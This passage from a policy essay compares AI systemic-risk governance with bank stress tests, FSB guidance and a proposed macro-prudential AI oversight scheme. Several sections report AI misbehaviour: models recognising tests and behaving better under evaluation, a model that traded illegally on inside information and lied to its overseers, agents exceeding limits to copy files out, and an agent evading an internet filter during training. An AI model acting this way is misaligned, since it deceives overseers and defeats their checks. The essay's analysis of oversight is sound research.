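| Criminals get the model | 50% | 40–60% | 0.8–1.2% |
| They use it against A | 20% | 5–40% | 0.25–2% |
| A is offline for two weeks | 10% | 2–30% | 0.2–3% |

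Only the last step can push the result above 2 percent by itself, so the hospital would learn more by asking A about its backups than by reading about what the newest models can do. The result is 0.04 percent if all three figures are at the bottom of their ranges and 7.2 percent if all are at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, so modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, repeats this thousands of times, and records how often each result occurs.

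Murray and colleagues' own method has more steps and estimates damage in money. They multiply the number of attackers using a type of cyberattack, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. If 100 gangs each attack five times a year, 2 percent of attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

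They first estimate these figures for attackers without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. They then ask experts how the figures would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular task in a standard hacking test, but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

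An advantage of this method is that its predictions can be shown to be wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, the modellers know to look for a mistake. A warning that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Language models playing the part of experts made estimates for all of them, and nine human experts made estimates for one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For that one, the models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

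Such differences grow when the estimates are multiplied. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage per success are each 60 percent lower than another's, its total is about 6 percent of the other's. In the ransomware case, the human and simulated estimates of how much AI raises the total risk sometimes differed by a factor of more than ten.

In two of the nine scenarios, the calculations suggested that the AI of the time reduced the risk. One was espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than for attackers without AI. That removed some of the rare, very costly cases and lowered the average, so part of the apparent reduction came from the estimating procedure. Murray and colleagues publish the numbers to invite criticism and advise against using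 the exact figures for decisions.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends the second approach. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows show what influences it. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of its causes. The three-step chain is a small network, in which criminals' access to the model influences whether they attack, and an attack influences whether A goes offline.

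The network can be used to update estimates when new evidence arrives. If investigators find that criminals already have the model, the first probability becomes 100 percent and the chance of losing A rises from 1 to 2 percent. The network can also be used to infer the cause of an outage. Suppose A has been offline for two weeks and nobody knows why. If other causes lead to such an outage in 4 percent of years, there is about a 20 percent chance that the AI-assisted attack was responsible.

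A network can also include a shared cause of several failures. Suppose the hospital has a standby contract with supplier B, which also has a 1 percent chance of going offline through such an attack. If the two risks were independent, the hospital would lose both suppliers in one year out of 10,000. But if the same criminals would attack both at once, with a 10 percent chance of an attack and then a 10 percent chance of losing each supplier, the hospital would lose both in one year out of 1,000.

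*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the copula as a mathematical tool for cases where nobody can identify the failures' shared cause. A copula keeps each failure's own probability but lets the modeller set how strongly the failures tend to occur together. For AI suppliers, there are few past failures from which to estimate that strength.

*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes a way to combine expert opinion with data. Suppose an expert puts the chance that an attack takes A offline at 10 percent, and the modellers count her opinion as 20 observed attacks, two of them successful. If realistic trials then produce four successes in ten, the combined estimate is six in 30, or 20 percent. If the modellers had counted her opinion as only five observations, the estimate would be 30 percent. With so few trials, the result depends heavily on how much weight the modellers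 give her opinion.

Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, so the two approaches differ mainly in purpose. Murray and colleagues trace particular attacks through to the damage they cause, while *Toward Risk Thresholds* is meant to measure how close AI is to a limit at which a developer or government should act. It finds that developers' own limits often depend on words such as "meaningful" and "material". American aviation rules are much more exact. As Murray and colleagues point out, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

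Large networks are difficult to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds* adds that the data may be biased, because security companies can have a commercial reason to exaggerate a threat. Even an accurate estimate would not determine how much risk a society should accept.

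### The workshop of 22 experts

In their 2026 paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It covered catastrophic misuse, meaning cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and some forms of loss of control. It did not cover diffuse social harms such as job losses or algorithmic bias. Murray and colleagues similarly do not claim that their method works for harms that build up gradually, such as disruption of the labour market. (The lead authors of both methods also led the workshop paper, so it is not an independent comparison, though it is frank about the weaknesses of each.)

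An accidental failure of supplier A was also outside the workshop's scope. It would be an event with a date and a list of victims, so the methods could probably be adapted to it, but the necessary data are missing. Nagaraj and Lee represent a bad update as one shock that hits every agent built on a model, and they say the central problem they leave unsolved is fitting their equations to real deployments.

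The participants' first difficulty was a lack of good evidence. They thought test scores can show that a model has a capability, but are little help in estimating how often people will misuse it or how much harm will follow. Incident records are incomplete, partly because developers tend to publicise good results more than failures. The usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped an attacker. Measuring what AI adds to attacks will also become harder, because there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

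Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. The participants considered using forecasters with good records on other subjects, who might lack the technical knowledge. They also considered language models, which are cheap and available, but using them to estimate the danger of language models is circular. If the models' estimates of their own abilities share an error, consulting several models would not reveal it.

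A more detailed model isn't necessarily more reliable. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Some participants warned that extra detail could create a "false sense of accuracy". They increasingly favoured running several simpler models and comparing the results, as climate scientists do.

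Nobody knows how to validate the results fully. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Researchers can still test individual parts of a risk model, for example by running a trial of how much better novice hackers do with an AI model's help. They can also vary the assumptions to see which ones change the conclusion. These checks can reveal a faulty part, but they cannot show that the modellers included every important route to disaster.

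It was also unclear who should build and maintain the models. Some participants wanted developers to produce a first version and outsiders to challenge it using their own information. The workshop paper recommends that no organisation both advise and audit the same developer. Participants also discussed having a central body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combine the results. They noted, however, that the panel's need for consensus had exposed it to political pressure and that it had tended to understate the pace of climate change.

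Participants generally agreed that modellers should update their work not only at fixed dates but also when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. That requires permanent staff and access to current data. Participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

### The record of bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have had much longer to practise, and their record is mixed. The American test of 2009 is the best-known success. The government had already put capital into the banks, but this had brought only temporary stability, according to a speech by the OCC (2010), which supervises national banks. Investors still didn't know how much the banks would lose. Supervisors tested the 19 largest banks at the same time, published the results for each, and told ten to raise a total of about $75 billion.

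Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in a speech that publishing the detailed results had let outside analysts check the findings, which helped restore confidence (Federal Reserve, 2010). Some observers had feared that publication would backfire. Bernanke later called the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" (Federal Reserve, 2013).

Bernanke was judging his own institution's work, and bank shares had begun to recover about two months before the results came out. The government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. A bank could therefore get a bad result without collapsing, which made it much safer for supervisors to be honest.

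The European stress test of July 2010 shows that a test can miss serious weaknesses in banks. Of the 91 banks tested, seven failed, but Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later the Irish government, which was struggling with the cost of saving its banks, asked the EU and the IMF for a rescue. In March 2011 a tougher Irish test found that four banks, including those two, needed another 24 billion euros. The European test had left out Anglo Irish Bank, which had some of the worst losses, and had counted possible losses on government bonds only if banks held the bonds for trading.

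*Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares the American, European and Irish tests using market measures, including bank share prices and the cost of insuring government debt against default. These measures show reasonably well whether investors believed a test, but they are less useful for judging whether it was right, since investors can believe a wrong result until the losses appear.

The American bank failures of 2023 followed a different mistake. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, a deep recession kept short-term interest rates near zero. Instead, the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than four percentage points within a year to fight inflation. This reduced the value of the long-term bonds that Silicon Valley Bank had bought, and the bank failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic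 in May.

The missing rate rise is only part of the explanation, because the Federal Reserve had not included any of the three banks in its 2022 test. With a better scenario, supervisors would have learned more about the banks that took part, but nothing about these three. Someone planning an AI exercise in early 2026 could just as easily have left out the testing company Irregular.

### Danielsson's critique

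These failures would not surprise the economist Jon Danielsson. He and Andreas Uthemann were writing about regulators who use AI, but their argument applies to any method that tries to learn about future crises from past ones.

Financial crises are rare. At a rate of one year in 43, there is a 79 percent chance of a decade passing without one, so a quiet decade is as poor a guide to the risk here as it was with the three suppliers. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for AI, because nobody has even a rough frequency for the simultaneous failure of a model and the essential services that depend on it.

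Warning systems for rare events also give many false alarms. Suppose a system identifies 90 percent of crisis years and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of normal years. On average, it would give nearly five false alarms for each correct warning. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that authorities monitoring the whole financial system would get so many false alarms that acting on them could prevent useful risk-taking.

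Each crisis also differs in detail. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that the underlying causes are the same, namely heavy borrowing, a rush for the safest assets, and markets so opaque that participants stop trusting each other. But supervisors have to regulate particular products and firms, and these change from one crisis to the next. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) consider it almost axiomatic that "crises emerge where the supervisors are not patrolling", because supervisors would have prevented a crisis in the areas they were watching.

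This is partly true by definition, but it doesn't show that testing is useless. When a supervisor finds a weakness and the bank repairs it, any crisis this prevented can't be counted alongside the crises that tests missed.

Danielsson's third point is that the system changes in response to its rules. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once an authority uses it for control. Governments once tried to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions. But workers and firms changed how they negotiated wages and set prices, and the pattern disappeared.

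Something similar could happen to an AI test. If the board tested the loss of the largest supplier every year, firms might move to the second largest to get a better result. Results would then improve each year while firms developed a new shared dependence that the test did not cover. The board could vary the scenario, but it would still have to rely on what firms said they would do. Daníelsson (2024) points out in *AI and Systemic Risk* that most reactions stay hidden until the system is under stress.

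### Where a test helps without a forecast

Supporters of stress tests can reply that a test doesn't have to predict a crisis to be useful. The Bank of England's exercise, which imagined ten days of falling markets, found that many firms planned to borrow money that banks didn't intend to lend. That mismatch existed whether or not the scenario ever happened. The European Central Bank made 28 banks carry out a recovery test, which gave their staff practice that would help after many kinds of attack.

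Danielsson and Uthemann partly agree. In 2025 they proposed direct links between a supervisor's AI and the AI systems of financial firms. The supervisor could describe a market shock, ask each system what it would do, combine the answers, and repeat the exercise with the resulting market prices. This could reveal whether many systems would sell at the same time, even if no one knows when a shock might come.

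This defence of testing works best for AI uses where an organisation can tell that a service has stopped and can practise doing without it. These include scheduling operations, screening payments, planning deliveries and answering customers. For these uses, it doesn't matter much if the scenario writers choose the wrong cause. A hospital, for example, needs the same staff and paper lists whatever has stopped its model.

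The defence is weaker when a model keeps working but gives wrong answers. If twelve insurers rely on a model that overrates certain companies, nobody knows when to start using the fallback. A board could still test the model on past cases with known outcomes, but that would find only the kinds of mistake the board had thought to look for. Gradual harms, such as staff losing skills or the public losing trust in information, don't suit an emergency exercise at all because there is no moment when the emergency begins.

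### Models that change or recognise a test

Stress tests of AI may also go out of date quickly, because suppliers replace their models. A hospital might successfully practise switching to supplier B's model in January, only for B to replace that model in May. If the new model handles the hospital's instructions differently, the January result no longer shows that the switch would work. The hospital would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major update by either supplier.

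Risk estimates also go out of date. The nine cyberattack models reflect the best AI systems of October 2025. They rely on test scores, which stop being informative once most systems get nearly everything right. The modellers then have to find a harder test and ask experts again what each score means.

Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Participants in the 2026 workshop listed it among their concerns about test data. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its test results will be better than its everyday performance.

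Suppose a bank's model wrongly freezes 1 percent of accounts when it detects that a crisis is simulated, and 10 percent otherwise. If it detects 80 percent of the simulations, the tester will measure an error rate of 2.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Running ten times as many cases would make that figure more precise but no closer to the 10 percent error rate in a real crisis. The tester could get a better estimate by mixing test cases into the model's ordinary work, or by comparing its test results with its later decisions.

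Asking the model about its behaviour is not a reliable check either. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model received private information, traded on it illegally and then lied to its human overseers. A supervisor using the AI-to-AI links that Danielsson and Uthemann propose would face the same problem, because a trading system might give a cautious answer to a hypothetical question but sell immediately in a real crash.

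Models can also make the opposite error and treat a real situation as a test, as in the breaches on Irregular's platform where a model carried on despite evidence that its target was real. A model that makes this error may do more damage than one that correctly identifies the situation as real.

Evaluation awareness matters much less in an exercise about losing supplier A, because the model is absent and the exercise tests the people, contracts and spare capacity that remain. People also know when they are in an exercise and may try harder than usual, but extra effort cannot hide a clinic's lack of paper records.

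### False assurance

Critics of quantified risk fear that a number or a pass mark will encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. This concern is partly justified. A hospital told that its chance of losing A is 1 percent would reject the standby contract, although the same evidence is also consistent with a 7 percent chance. An investor who bought shares in an Irish bank because it had passed the July 2010 stress test would have been worse off than one who had ignored the result.

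A hospital that decides against the contract without estimating the chance is still acting as if it were below 2 percent. If one manager thinks the chance is 0.5 percent and another thinks it is 5 percent, both might call it "low" and never discover that they disagree.

Some decisions also need less accuracy than others. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals but rank remedies in the same order. Suppose the yearly damage from losing A is $10 million in one model and $100 million in the other, but in both, spare capacity at B would reduce it more than better monitoring. A board could recommend the spare capacity first without knowing which total was right. It would need much better evidence to declare that A's risk was low enough to ignore.

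A low risk estimate deserves particular suspicion because modellers can include only some of the possible scenarios and may miss the most important ones. The workshop participants thought that many current estimates might therefore be lower bounds. Experts can also exaggerate the risk of the scenarios they do include, so a high estimate is a reason to investigate but not proof of danger.

If the board gave supplier A an overall pass, A would probably advertise it, and customers might cancel their fallback contracts. It would be safer to publish the failures tested, the range of estimates, the kinds of firm left out, and the model version the results apply to. This would reassure A's customers less than a pass would, but the hospital would know whether anyone had checked that B could take it on.

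## Turning an assessment into action

Suppose an AI stability board has run the exercise with supplier A and told health ministries that 18 hospitals could stop work if a government cut A off. The board wants the hospitals to test their fallbacks, and it wants supplier B to serve hospitals first. If it were built like the FSB, it could not order either step. It would depend on the health ministries, which can usually instruct hospitals but have no authority over B.

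Financial bodies without legal power have still influenced governments and firms, mainly by making inaction visible. The most detailed plan for AI would go further and tie restrictions to a model's risk score, but nobody has tried it.

### Recommendations and the duty to reply

A recommendation is easy to ignore unless somebody checks whether it was followed. The FSB checks through peer review. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has a stronger tool, often called "act or explain". Under its founding regulation of 2010, a government or supervisor that receives an ESRB recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. Those that receive only an ESRB warning don't have to reply. If the ESRB finds a justification inadequate, it informs the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. It can also make its recommendations public.

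An AI board could use the same procedure. Suppose it recommends that three health ministries make their hospitals test a fallback. One ministry sets a date, another replies that its hospitals can already work on paper for two weeks, and the third doesn't reply. The board can check the second ministry's answer against its exercise, in which eight hospitals had no fallback. It can also publish the fact that the third didn't reply, although a ministry that doesn't mind the embarrassment can still do nothing.

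Peer review has the same limit. In 2025 a team led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, reviewed how the FSB monitors its members. Its interim findings were that members had not fully implemented the agreed reforms "despite the active programme of implementation monitoring" (Mondo Visione, *Incomplete Reform Implementation Leaves Financial System Vulnerable To Shocks, Warns FSB Chair*, 2025). An AI board would probably do no better at first, because its members would have less power at home than financial regulators do.

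### The FSB's twelve sound practices

The FSB used its soft powers on AI in 2026. It published a draft of twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October.

The FSB's June draft describes the practices as a menu rather than an international standard. Four concern how the whole firm is run, such as the board's responsibility for AI strategy. Six cover individual uses of AI, from choosing a model to deciding how closely people should supervise it. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

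The practice on suppliers comes closest to addressing systemic risk, but under the draft, firms are to manage concentration "at the individual financial institution". Each firm should record its AI suppliers and, for important uses, prepare to switch suppliers or do the work by hand. These steps don't address the problem of firms all planning to switch to the same supplier, as A's customers did.

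The draft suggests that firms explore joint scenario tests with their AI suppliers, which could reveal B's limited capacity. It also describes a shared library of scenarios kept by a British industry group. In one of the library's 2026 scenarios, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud. However, the practices make nobody responsible for organising a joint test or adding up the firms' plans.

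The final version is stricter about AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now specify clearly when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change took four months, which is quick for an international body.

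Voluntary guidance can still affect firms through their supervisors. The law firm Skadden's note *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervision, and advises firms to compare their own controls with them and keep a central inventory of AI uses. A bank without an inventory may soon have to explain why to its supervisor. If banks kept these inventories in a common format, a stability board could combine them to see which banks depend on A.

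The FSB did not intend the practices to cover all of its concerns. Another law firm, Orrick (2026), notes that the FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help firms respond to them.

### Bailey's August letter

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned the G20 about frontier models in a letter dated 28 August and published three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders", Roland reports in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026).

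Bailey also warned that the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole market, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. The FSB's press release reports that he also urged financial firms to make sure that they could recover from an attack and that their critical suppliers were resilient.

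The letter covered the shared suppliers that the sound practices leave to each firm, but it was only two pages long and no minister had to answer it. If it had been an ESRB recommendation, each government would have had to say whether it had a procedure for managing the release of frontier models, and the answers would have shown which countries had none.

### From finder to defenders

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for giving an AI authority firmer tools. Pranav Mehta, of the research programme MATS in Berkeley, combines a reporting system with safety requirements modelled on bank capital requirements. The scheme is untested and covers only models that laboratories use internally, for research, testing and their own production work. Mehta starts with these because laboratories often use their most capable models before releasing them, when few rules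 apply. Released models would be added in a later phase. The scheme would cover the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but not the loss of supplier A.

Suppose an outside tester discovers a trick that makes one laboratory's research agent ignore its limits and copy files to an outside server. Mehta would call this tester a "finder", a term that also covers laboratory employees, independent researchers and government evaluators. In the report, the finder describes the evidence, where the laboratory uses the agent, the security around the agent and the agent's latest risk scores.

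The report goes to a coordinator, a government office that ranks reports by possible damage, whether anyone has confirmed a breach, and signs of the same problem elsewhere. A week later, a second laboratory reports that the same trick works on its agent. Neither laboratory knows about the other's report, but the coordinator can tell that both have the same weakness.

The coordinator passes both reports to the "defenders" responsible for loss of control. Mehta proposes three other groups of defenders, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group has plans ready, so the defenders can immediately recommend disconnecting the agents, withdrawing their access and warning other laboratories. The defenders include government evaluators, outside experts and laboratory staff, who step aside if a report concerns their employer. The most serious cases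 go to the US National Security Council.

Mehta also wants the coordinator to track what laboratories have in common, including cloud providers, training data and evaluation tools. Such tracking could have helped with the breaches on Irregular's testing platform, which four laboratories disclosed one by one. A coordinator with all four reports could have immediately asked who else used the platform.

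But the reports would be voluntary. In Mehta's American version, laboratories would send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate them. Neither agency can require laboratories to report AI incidents or punish them for not doing so.

### Three measures and a worked example

Mehta would use three measures to decide how strictly a laboratory must control a model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

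ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective number of operations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry at the time. Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach of very capable models, because an isolated model would otherwise score close to zero even though it could later be connected to other systems.

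Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model fail:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

An hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the laboratory or can only send the model questions and can't see its internals. The Alignment Robustness Score has no formula yet. It would run from 0 to 1 and reflect how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure.

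In his appendix, Mehta works through an invented example, Model X, a research agent used by about 400 people inside one laboratory. The laboratory trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations. Mehta puts its autonomy at 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. He puts its reach at 0.15 (0.10 to 0.25) because it writes code that other systems use.

With the best guesses, ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, so that a laboratory gains nothing by withholding information. That gives about 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for his strictest tier.

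Mehta attributes this result to the laboratory's incomplete account of the agent's tools, which widened the range for autonomy, but uncertainty about reach matters more. If the laboratory proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10^25, in the top tier. If it proved that reach was 0.15, the score would fall to about 3.8 × 10^25 and drop out of that tier. The laboratory would therefore do better to document which other systems depend on the agent's code, which a stability board would also most want to know.

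The second measure is based on tests by three groups:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside testers | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the top tier is 1,000, so Model X is 412 short. The institute would need 1,030 more hours to close the gap with its present access, but only 412 with full access, which gives the laboratory a good reason to expand that access. However, the laboratory could also close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, less than a year's work for one person. Mehta would discount repeated tests, which would make this harder, but the minimum doesn't require any outside testing.

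Model X scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because it behaves less reliably on long tasks. Because its results are poor on all three measures, the laboratory must limit the model's network access, stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit, and add no users or tools. Independent evaluators must test the model before the laboratory can apply for a lower tier. The numbers are placeholders, so the example shows how the scheme would work but not whether it would put the right models in the top tier.

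### Designation and buffers that tighten in a surge

Bank supervisors demand more capital from systemically important banks. Mehta would similarly designate "Systemically Important AI Institutions", the laboratories whose failure would be dangerous to the rest because of their capabilities, computing power or links to other systems. A designated laboratory would face stricter requirements based on everything it runs, so it could not avoid the top tier by splitting one model into five versions, each with a fifth of the users.

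Mehta would designate major computing providers, but a small testing company such as Irregular could easily be missed. An AI board would need a separate criterion for designating small suppliers that several laboratories cannot replace.

The requirements would also change with the speed of AI progress. Laboratories would have to do more testing and accept tighter limits during a surge, and the requirements would ease when progress slowed. Mehta's proposal parallels Basel III, under which authorities can make banks build up extra capital while lending is growing fast and let them use it when lending collapses. He expects politicians to tolerate changing requirements longer than ones that only get stricter.

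The signal would be a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the designated laboratories' combined ECAR was rising, but also on dangerous-capability tests and scores on standard tasks for AI agents. The coordinator would have to explain its decision publicly but would not have to follow the index. If a model crossed a preset danger threshold, controls could tighten immediately.

The index is flawed because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. Suppose three laboratories use equal computing power and have equal reach, and score 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for autonomy, for a total of 2.4. If the leader then doubles its agent's autonomy, it still scores 1, but the others fall to 0.4 and 0.3, so the total drops to 1.7. Combined ECAR would fall by 29 percent during the kind of surge it should detect. The other two signals might catch the surge, and so would a rise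 in computing power. A fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Mehta acknowledges four limits to his analogy. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk through market prices, but nothing comparable exists for a laboratory's safety. Lending booms last for years, whereas AI can change within weeks or months. And a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but no institution could undo the spread of a dangerous AI system.

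The lack of a balance sheet may be a deeper problem than he suggests. Capital absorbs a loss even if the supervisor didn't foresee its cause. Testing hours help only if the testers find the flaw that later matters, so a laboratory could meet every requirement and still have no protection against a flaw they missed. Mehta's limits on network access and tools are more like capital, because they reduce the damage from failures nobody predicted.

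His last point depends on the kind of failure. Nobody can recall a stolen model once criminals have copied it. But governments could arrange in advance for other suppliers to keep spare capacity for hospitals in case supplier A goes offline, much as they arrange emergency funding for banks. The FSB published a peer review of such public funding in October 2026. The spare capacity would have to exist before the crisis, since a government cannot create computing power as quickly as a central bank can create money.

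To answer the objection about speed, Mehta proposes updating the scores over weeks or months and tightening controls at once when a test result is dangerous. This is reasonable if the tests are reliable, but a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do won't trigger the tighter controls. The scores may also be out of date soon after officials agree on them.

Mehta himself raises a more serious objection, that the scheme could borrow banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. He answers that he is copying the function of the banking rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would test and correct the measures. In these exercises, one team would stage an incident, such as an employee stealing a model, and a second team would respond. Observers would record how quickly the second team got the report and acted on it.

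A staged theft would be a good test of the reporting system but a poor test of the scores, because a fast response would not show whether models with a high ECAR do more damage than models with a low one. To test the scores, researchers could score the models involved in the breaches of 2026 and compare them with similar models that caused no trouble. With so few cases, the result would be rough, but it might show that a measure was useless. Until then, the reporting system looks more valuable than the scores, and a government could set it up without them.

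### Capture, state abuse and gaming

An authority with these powers could end up serving the companies it oversees. Laboratories can lobby it, hire its officials and offer expertise it lacks. Mehta would make officials wait before joining a laboratory, publish their private meetings with companies, and employ enough technical staff to check companies' claims. He also notes that heavy paperwork can help large laboratories by driving out small ones, so he would place most of it on designated firms.

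Openness helps too. The Financial Stability Board (2026) published the comments it received on its sound practices. Respondents included banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, and groups such as AI Standards Lab. Outsiders can therefore compare the draft, the comments and the final text to see whose requests succeeded. This comparison doesn't reveal informal pressure, which may matter more.

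The government could also abuse the system. Mehta worries that officials might use safety reports to spy on laboratories, force them to help intelligence services or punish those out of favour. His choice of the Bureau of Industry and Security to receive the reports makes this harder to avoid. The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, whose order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. A laboratory that reported a dangerous capability there would be alerting the department that could cut off its customers. Some would report anyway, but others might search less thoroughly for problems.

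Mehta would therefore limit by law what officials can do with the reports, collect no model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or user data, and let courts review decisions. He also wants the legislature to renew the authority periodically, which would make it harder for a hostile government to inherit the system. But large shared failures are rare, so after several quiet years legislators could easily conclude that the authority was unnecessary and let it lapse.

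Laboratories may also improve their scores without becoming safer. Banks did this by using flattering assumptions to calculate their own risks, so the Basel Committee set a floor. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank whose risk-weighted assets come to 100 under the standard method will have to count at least 72.5, even if its own method gives a lower figure. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, outside audits, and publishing the laboratory's score beside the standard one. If the makers of Model X put its autonomy at 0.35 when the table value was 0.70, everyone could see that they had halved its ECAR. These measures work best against manipulation that the tables were designed to prevent.

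Designation also depends on who is in office. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four American nonbank firms in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, and by the end of 2018 none was still designated. MetLife had won in court, while General Electric's finance arm had sold off much of its business, arguably the result supervisors wanted. Mehta notes that the council tightened its rules in 2023 and proposed partly reversing the change in March 2026. A laboratory facing an expensive designation might reasonably wait for the next election instead of complying.

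### The pauses of 2026 and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own work in the summer of 2026, without a coordinator. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the measures the two companies took in August. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported a further pause by OpenAI in September.

| Company | What it stopped | When it restarted, or would |
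|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training its latest models for deployment; its largest planned training run | After two weeks; the large run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Once it was confident of additional safeguards |

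These pauses are evidence that laboratories will sometimes stop without an order. Laboratories can also act faster than an international board, which would first have to consult its members. But each laboratory decided for itself what was dangerous, what to stop and when it was safe to continue.

A coordinating body could have asked Google, Meta and xAI in August whether they had the same weaknesses. It could also have sent independent evaluators to check the new safeguards before OpenAI restarted its large run. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. An outside evaluator could have tried that route before the agent did, though the incident doesn't prove that the August restart was premature, since it may have involved a different system.

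Competition makes separate pauses harder to sustain, because a laboratory that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues. Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A coordinator could have proposed the same restriction to every laboratory on the same day, so that each would have lost less by pausing. Private agreements among rivals to delay products could also break competition law, so it would be safer for a public authority to make the proposal. Some laboratories might still have refused. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

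On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton's appointment may worry companies that are afraid of sharing their secrets with intelligence services.

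Like the FSB's sound practices, the accord's main measures work inside each company. Six auditors could each approve a laboratory's or chipmaker's controls without noticing that several of their clients relied on the same testing firm. A coordinating body could give all six auditors the same questions about shared suppliers and compare the answers. It could then send each company a recommendation and publish the reply, or note publicly that the company hadn't replied. The companies could agree to this arrangement without a new law.
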